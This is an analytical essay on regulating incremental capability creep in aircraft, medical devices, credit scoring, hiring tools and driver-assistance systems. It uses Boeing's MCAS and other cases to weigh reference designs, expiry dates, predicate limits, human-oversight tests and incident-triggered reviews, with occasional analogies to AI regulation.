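Boeing's handling of MCAS, the software that contributed to the two crashes, was incremental classification applied to a single function. The 737 already had Speed Trim, which automatically adjusts the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim and use the name MCAS only inside the company. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan. The meeting's records appear in the *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee.

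Boeing designed the 737 MAX so that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than "Level B" training, which a lecture or computer course can provide. The highest level requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft.

The comparison with Speed Trim was technically accurate, as the report concedes, and Boeing gave the FAA some material that described MCAS as new. But after the FAA's initial review, AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports, Boeing raised the distance MCAS could move the stabiliser in about ten seconds from roughly 0.6 degrees to 2.5, a fourfold increase. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had submitted no documents detailing the 2016 change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification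 engineers did not.

Comparing MCAS with its original version would have caught this, even if the earliest version available for comparison was the one in Boeing's first briefings. A rule that any function whose authority grows by more than half must go back to the engineers who first reviewed it would also have caught it. But either safeguard would have worked only if Boeing had been required to report how much authority MCAS had.

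JATR also found a gap in what counts as part of a change. The sensor that gave MCAS false readings was the same as on the previous 737, and none of the changes affected it, so it was outside the review, even though the new software relied on it. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine areas "affecting a change", and that they assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the maker shows otherwise. This would take more work, because the maker would have to rule out interactions that nobody has reason to suspect. It would also suit AI systems, whose behaviour can depend heavily on an old database or tool that the developer has not changed.

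### A fixed reference and a cap on total change

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress told the FAA to revise the process with other countries. Six aviation authorities, including those of the EU and China, responded with the proposals in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022). Under these proposals, regulators would judge whether a change is substantial by comparing the aircraft with a "reference type design", normally the version that first received the certificate. A manufacturer could use a later version as the reference only by showing that the whole aircraft met every current requirement without exceptions.

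Of the proposals for comparison, this one best addresses capability creep. Only a full review resets the count, much as in the EU Code's rule on reference models. The burden falls mainly on makers of old designs, who would have to re-examine parts they never meant to change.

Someone still has to decide how much total change is too much. The Rulemaking Committee proposed that an airliner should need a new certificate when its accumulated changes meet at least three of five criteria. Applying them to the 737 MAX 8, with the 1967 design as the reference, gives roughly this result:

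| Criterion | Does the MAX 8 meet it? |
|---|---|
| New main layout or construction, such as a high wing or an all-composite airframe | No |
| Large airframe change, such as a wing area more than 30% bigger | Probably |
| Accumulated system changes that extensively affect the aircraft's architecture or critical parts of the crew's interface | Debatable |
| New principle of propulsion | No |
| More than 45% more thrust or maximum take-off weight | Yes, about 50 tonnes became about 82 |

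The MAX 8 is only about 4% heavier than the 737-800 it replaced, which could weigh about 79 tonnes. Measured against a different reference, the increase is 64%. Even then, the aircraft would need a new certificate only if, in the FAA's judgement, its systems had changed enough.

The proposal is weakest on autonomy. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee considers that a change to an aircraft's systems, such as cutting the number of flight crew, would not on its own justify a new certificate. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) lists a move from piloted to autonomous operation among changes that could invalidate the original assumptions. That would make the change significant, so current rules would apply to the affected parts, but not, by itself, substantial enough to require a new certificate. A maker could in principle remove the pilots from an existing airframe and keep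 the old certificate, as long as the wings, engines and weight stayed much the same.

The committee defends multiple criteria with historical examples. The thrust of the Piper Cub, a light aircraft, grew by more than 400% between its early and final variants, which spanned two certificates. The Cessna 560XL's weight and thrust rose by up to 87%, while those of Airbus's single-aisle jets rose by about 30%. Regulators did not investigate the whole aircraft again in any of these cases. The wide range of increases is a good argument against applying a single percentage to every design. However, the examples are poor evidence that the growth was harmless, because regulators perhaps should have done more.

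A cap of this kind gives makers a reason to stop at 44%, or to meet two criteria and avoid the third. Reference designs can also become outdated. Under the 2026 addendum, one certificate could have several reference designs, each tied to the rules in force when the maker first applied. In one of the committee's examples, a maker applies in February 2023 and finishes in December 2029, and the new reference only has to meet the rules of early 2023. The committee argues that changing the requirements during a long project could prevent planned safety improvements.

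All of this remains advice. The Rulemaking Committee delivered its addendum in July 2026 and still does not generally favour using a reference design other than the version the maker is changing.

### Expiry dates and regular full reviews

A regulator could also require a fresh assessment after a set time, regardless of the size of any changes. Congress asked the FAA to consider banning amendments to type certificates past a fixed age. According to the FAA, the research organisation MITRE weighed the costs and benefits for the agency and advised against a ban, and the six authorities reached much the same conclusion. MITRE thought regulators could get a similar result more cheaply by identifying the standards most critical to safety and allowing fewer exceptions to them. The authorities also suggested deciding, for each new safety rule, whether exceptions should end after a certain date.

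Congress had already set a deadline for one important standard. The 2020 act required any airliner that the FAA certified after 27 December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Two new versions of the MAX were not ready in time. Boeing lobbied for months, Shepardson (2022) reported in *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*. On 20 December, congressional leaders attached a waiver to a government funding bill, which Congress passed later that week. In return, Boeing had to add safety upgrades to all versions of the MAX over the next few years, according to Fox Business' *Congress includes waiver for Boeing's new 737 MAX jets*.

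The outcome had some benefits. Existing aircraft, which the deadline would never have covered, got improvements, and pilots kept similar cockpits across the fleet. But the largest manufacturer with the oldest design, the company the deadline was meant for, obtained an exemption. An expiry date works only if legislators are willing to enforce it against a popular product.

Europe has more experience with regular renewal. Its 2017 medical device rules limit certificates to five years. Notified bodies could not keep up with moving older devices to the new rules, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 or 2028 to avoid shortages. A revision the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would replace the five-year limit with periodic reviews based on risk.

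The right interval depends on how quickly the product changes. If a developer releases an update every three months and each makes a system 10% more capable, the system will be 46% more capable after a year and almost seven times as capable after five. Six months, the interval for reports on the most capable models under the EU Code of Practice, is much more sensible for AI than five years. But developers could still release their largest updates just after each review, so a fixed interval works best as a backstop to a rule triggered by changes to the system.

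### Retiring old or recalled predicates

Regulators could limit which products may serve as predicates, the earlier products to which a new medical device is compared. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, traces the predicates of WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020, back to 1991. The chain includes products without AI, and records of links before 1991 no longer exist.

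An age limit would do little about such chains. Most AI devices have a recent predicate, so a ten-year limit would not affect them, however long the chains behind them. A company with an old predicate could name one of that predicate's newer descendants instead. Age is also a poor indicator of danger, as Everhart's recall data showed.

There is better evidence for disqualifying recalled predicates, because devices that relied on them had a much higher risk of a serious recall. The rule should cover only unresolved design faults, since a recall over a bad batch of screws gives no reason to doubt a new model. Companies might respond by naming a near-identical device that had not been recalled, or by delaying a recall that would block their next product. The rule also doesn't prevent gradual change, since the last device in a chain can differ greatly from the first even if every device in it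 is safe.

A limit on the number of steps would address creep more directly. The FDA could require every fifth device in a chain to produce its own clinical evidence, or require each new device to show how it differs from the most recent earlier device that had such evidence. Manufacturers would pay for a trial only occasionally. The second rule is fairer, because under the first, the company that happened to make the fifth device would have to pay for a trial when the makers of the previous four had not.

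Kim thinks that comparison should not be the basis for reviewing machine learning at all. Two models with the same architecture and training data can perform differently, so their shared technology is weak evidence that they are equally safe. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data from outside their original training and test sets. Performance fell by five per cent or less in about half of the systems, and by more than twenty per cent in a few. Kim would consider making the FDA's drug centre, or a new specialised centre, responsible for medical AI.

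The findings are a strong reason to test each model on new patients, but a weaker reason to move away from device law, which already required ScreenPoint to test its mammography software on the new task. A new centre would achieve nothing if it accepted the same thin evidence.

### Judging what the human really does

A rule that depends on human supervision can be based on who formally decides or on who in fact determines the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice chose the second approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023.

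SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had worked the score out. EU data-protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bad enough score led to refusal almost every time.

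The judges also saw that the formal reading would let both the lender and SCHUFA avoid responsibility. The lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not refused the loan.

A company cannot easily defeat this test by adding a signature. The drawback is that a company cannot always know beforehand how heavily its customers will rely on a score. Agreement rates are also ambiguous. If staff accept 98% of a program's recommendations, they may be approving them blindly, or the program may be right that often. Regulators could tell the difference by planting errors. Airport security services already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are looking. A hospital or an employer could do the same with a few wrong recommendations, as long as somebody removed them before they affected anyone.

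New York City's law on automated hiring tools, enforced since July 2023, uses a narrower test. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

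If an employer gives a program's score a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and a CV 20%, the tool appears to fall outside the law because the score does not outweigh every other criterion. Raising the score's weight to 41% and lowering the interview's to 39% would bring the tool under the law, though few candidates would notice the difference.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have broken the law, but some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have concluded that theirs was out of scope, which the law lets them do without telling anyone. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish these cases from noncompliance.

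Weak enforcement also contributed. The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and it sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. A broader definition would not have fixed the weak enforcement, but a duty to register each claim that a tool is out of scope would have given the department a list to check. The EU AI Act has such a duty for exempt systems.

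### Labels and liability for self-driving cars

British law sets a test to separate driver assistance from automation. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that no individual is controlling the car or monitoring it in order to step in immediately. Authorisation shifts much of the responsibility from the person in the driver's seat, who can no longer be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, to a named company.

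The test sets a high bar for calling a car self-driving, but it does not require companies to seek authorisation for systems that could meet it. A company that never does so can keep improving its driver assistance while customers remain liable, as Tesla has done in the United States. Britain's act therefore also makes it an offence to use certain protected terms for cars without authorisation, or to advertise them in ways likely to confuse people about what they can do. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so evidence of its effects will take time.

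Some evidence suggests that a system's name affects what drivers think is safe. In a 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than a third said so of systems with other names. But these were survey answers, and someone who has used a car for a year may have learned more from the car than from the name. Companies can also easily change the name. A ban on certain terms deals with false expectations at the time of sale, but has little effect on the complacency that develops when a system works well.

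China has gone further within the assistance category. In March 2025 a Xiaomi car hit a barrier on a motorway in Anhui province shortly after the driver took over from the assistance system, killing three people. The following month the industry ministry tightened control of software updates and told carmakers to stop exaggerating what assistance systems could do and to stop using customers to test unfinished features. That September it published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems that included driver monitoring requirements. It planned to apply the standard from 2027.

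These rules address creep without requiring anyone to decide whether a system "really" belongs at Level 3. A carmaker has to show that its assistance is safe for the kind of driver who will use it, and a major update requires another review by the regulator. This slows updates, including those that repair faults, so the regulator needs a quick route for urgent repairs. Companies will probably try to use that route for new features.

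Philip Koopman, who argued that Tesla had placed FSD at the wrong level, has proposed using liability instead. If a car crashes with driver assistance switched on and its driver inattentive, the law would presume the product was defective. Manufacturers can currently argue that the driver had a duty to watch. Under Koopman's proposal, the driver's inattention would count against the company, because it built the monitoring system and sold the car to ordinary people, who predictably lose concentration.

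The proposal has a large practical advantage, because it works at any level of automation and doesn't require a regulator to identify when supervision stopped being real. It would also give the manufacturer a reason to improve monitoring each time it improved the driving. The hardest objection is that drivers may deliberately defeat the monitoring, for instance by holding a photograph up to the camera. It would be sensible to let the manufacturer rebut the presumption by proving that a driver did this, but rebuttal should not be too easy if a photograph can fool its camera.

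Liability also applies only after somebody has been hurt, and a court may then need years and the car's own data to establish what the driver was doing. The presumption would therefore have to come with a duty on manufacturers to hand over that data, because otherwise they would benefit from losing it.

### Incident reports that reopen a classification

Every rule applied before sale will miss something, so regulators need a way to reclassify products afterwards. Many already collect incident reports, but few have rules under which a report automatically triggers a review of the product's category.

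The months between the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total, show why that matters. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual to tell pilots how to respond if the stabiliser moved without their command. It did not ground the aircraft or withdraw its approval of MCAS. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

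The inspector general's 2021 audit, quoted in AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. According to the House Transportation Committee, the agency's own draft review after that crash concluded that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the system properly from Boeing's documents. Boeing also had not told the FAA or its customers that one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and had judged the condition "catastrophic".

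A rule could have required a fresh assessment of any automatic function implicated in a fatal crash, with the aircraft grounded or the function disabled until the assessment was complete. In this case, the rule would almost certainly have saved lives. But early suspicions about a crash are often wrong, so the rule would also ground safe aircraft, at great expense to airlines. A regulator could limit that expense by reopening the assessment automatically but deciding separately whether to suspend use.

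For products with many small failures, the trigger should be a failure rate. Thirty crashes among a million cars are less worrying than three among ten thousand, but a trigger based on the number of reports would catch only the first fleet. Calculating a rate requires a measure of use, such as miles driven, which NHTSA's crash reports lack.

Companies can defeat a reporting rule by hiding details, defining incidents narrowly or failing to look for incidents. Some failures, such as tumours missed by diagnostic software, rarely reach the regulator. A regulator would learn more about such software by regularly testing it on cases with known answers than by waiting for complaints.

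### When a strict threshold backfires

Manufacturers' main objection to all these rules is that a strict threshold can make products less safe. The Rulemaking Committee argues that companies will avoid changes that might require a new type certificate, and so leave older, worse equipment in service. In its example, modifications that raised the horsepower of small aircraft by 73% to 188% helped some of them climb over obstacles, but a cap on total change could have counted against such modifications. A new certificate can also bring in requirements unrelated to the improvement, such as current noise and emissions standards, which might lead an owner who wanted a safer engine to keep the old one.

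Rogers found gains after the FDA deregulated certain types of device, which gives this objection some independent support. But the agency chose which types to deregulate, and they were probably among the safer ones.

Thresholds also change how companies describe and design their products. The clearest documented example is Boeing's concern to keep pilot training at Level B. Critics of strict rules can say that the threshold gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. Defenders can answer that Boeing succeeded because the FAA let the company's description determine how closely anyone examined the software. The name would have mattered much less if the agency had asked how far the software could move the stabiliser.

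Two design changes would reduce the harm. The first is to replace a single threshold with graded duties, so that a product slightly above the threshold needs one extra test and only a much-changed product needs a full review. A company then saves little by stopping just short of the threshold. *Silent Updates* proposes a system of this kind, which matches the level of review to measured changes in an AI model.

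The other is an exemption for safety improvements, which the committee wants the FAA to add to the rule on new certificates. It would help the owner of the small aircraft with the better engine. But it would need a test of the finished product, because almost any added capability can have a safety purpose. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up, and could have called that change a safety improvement.
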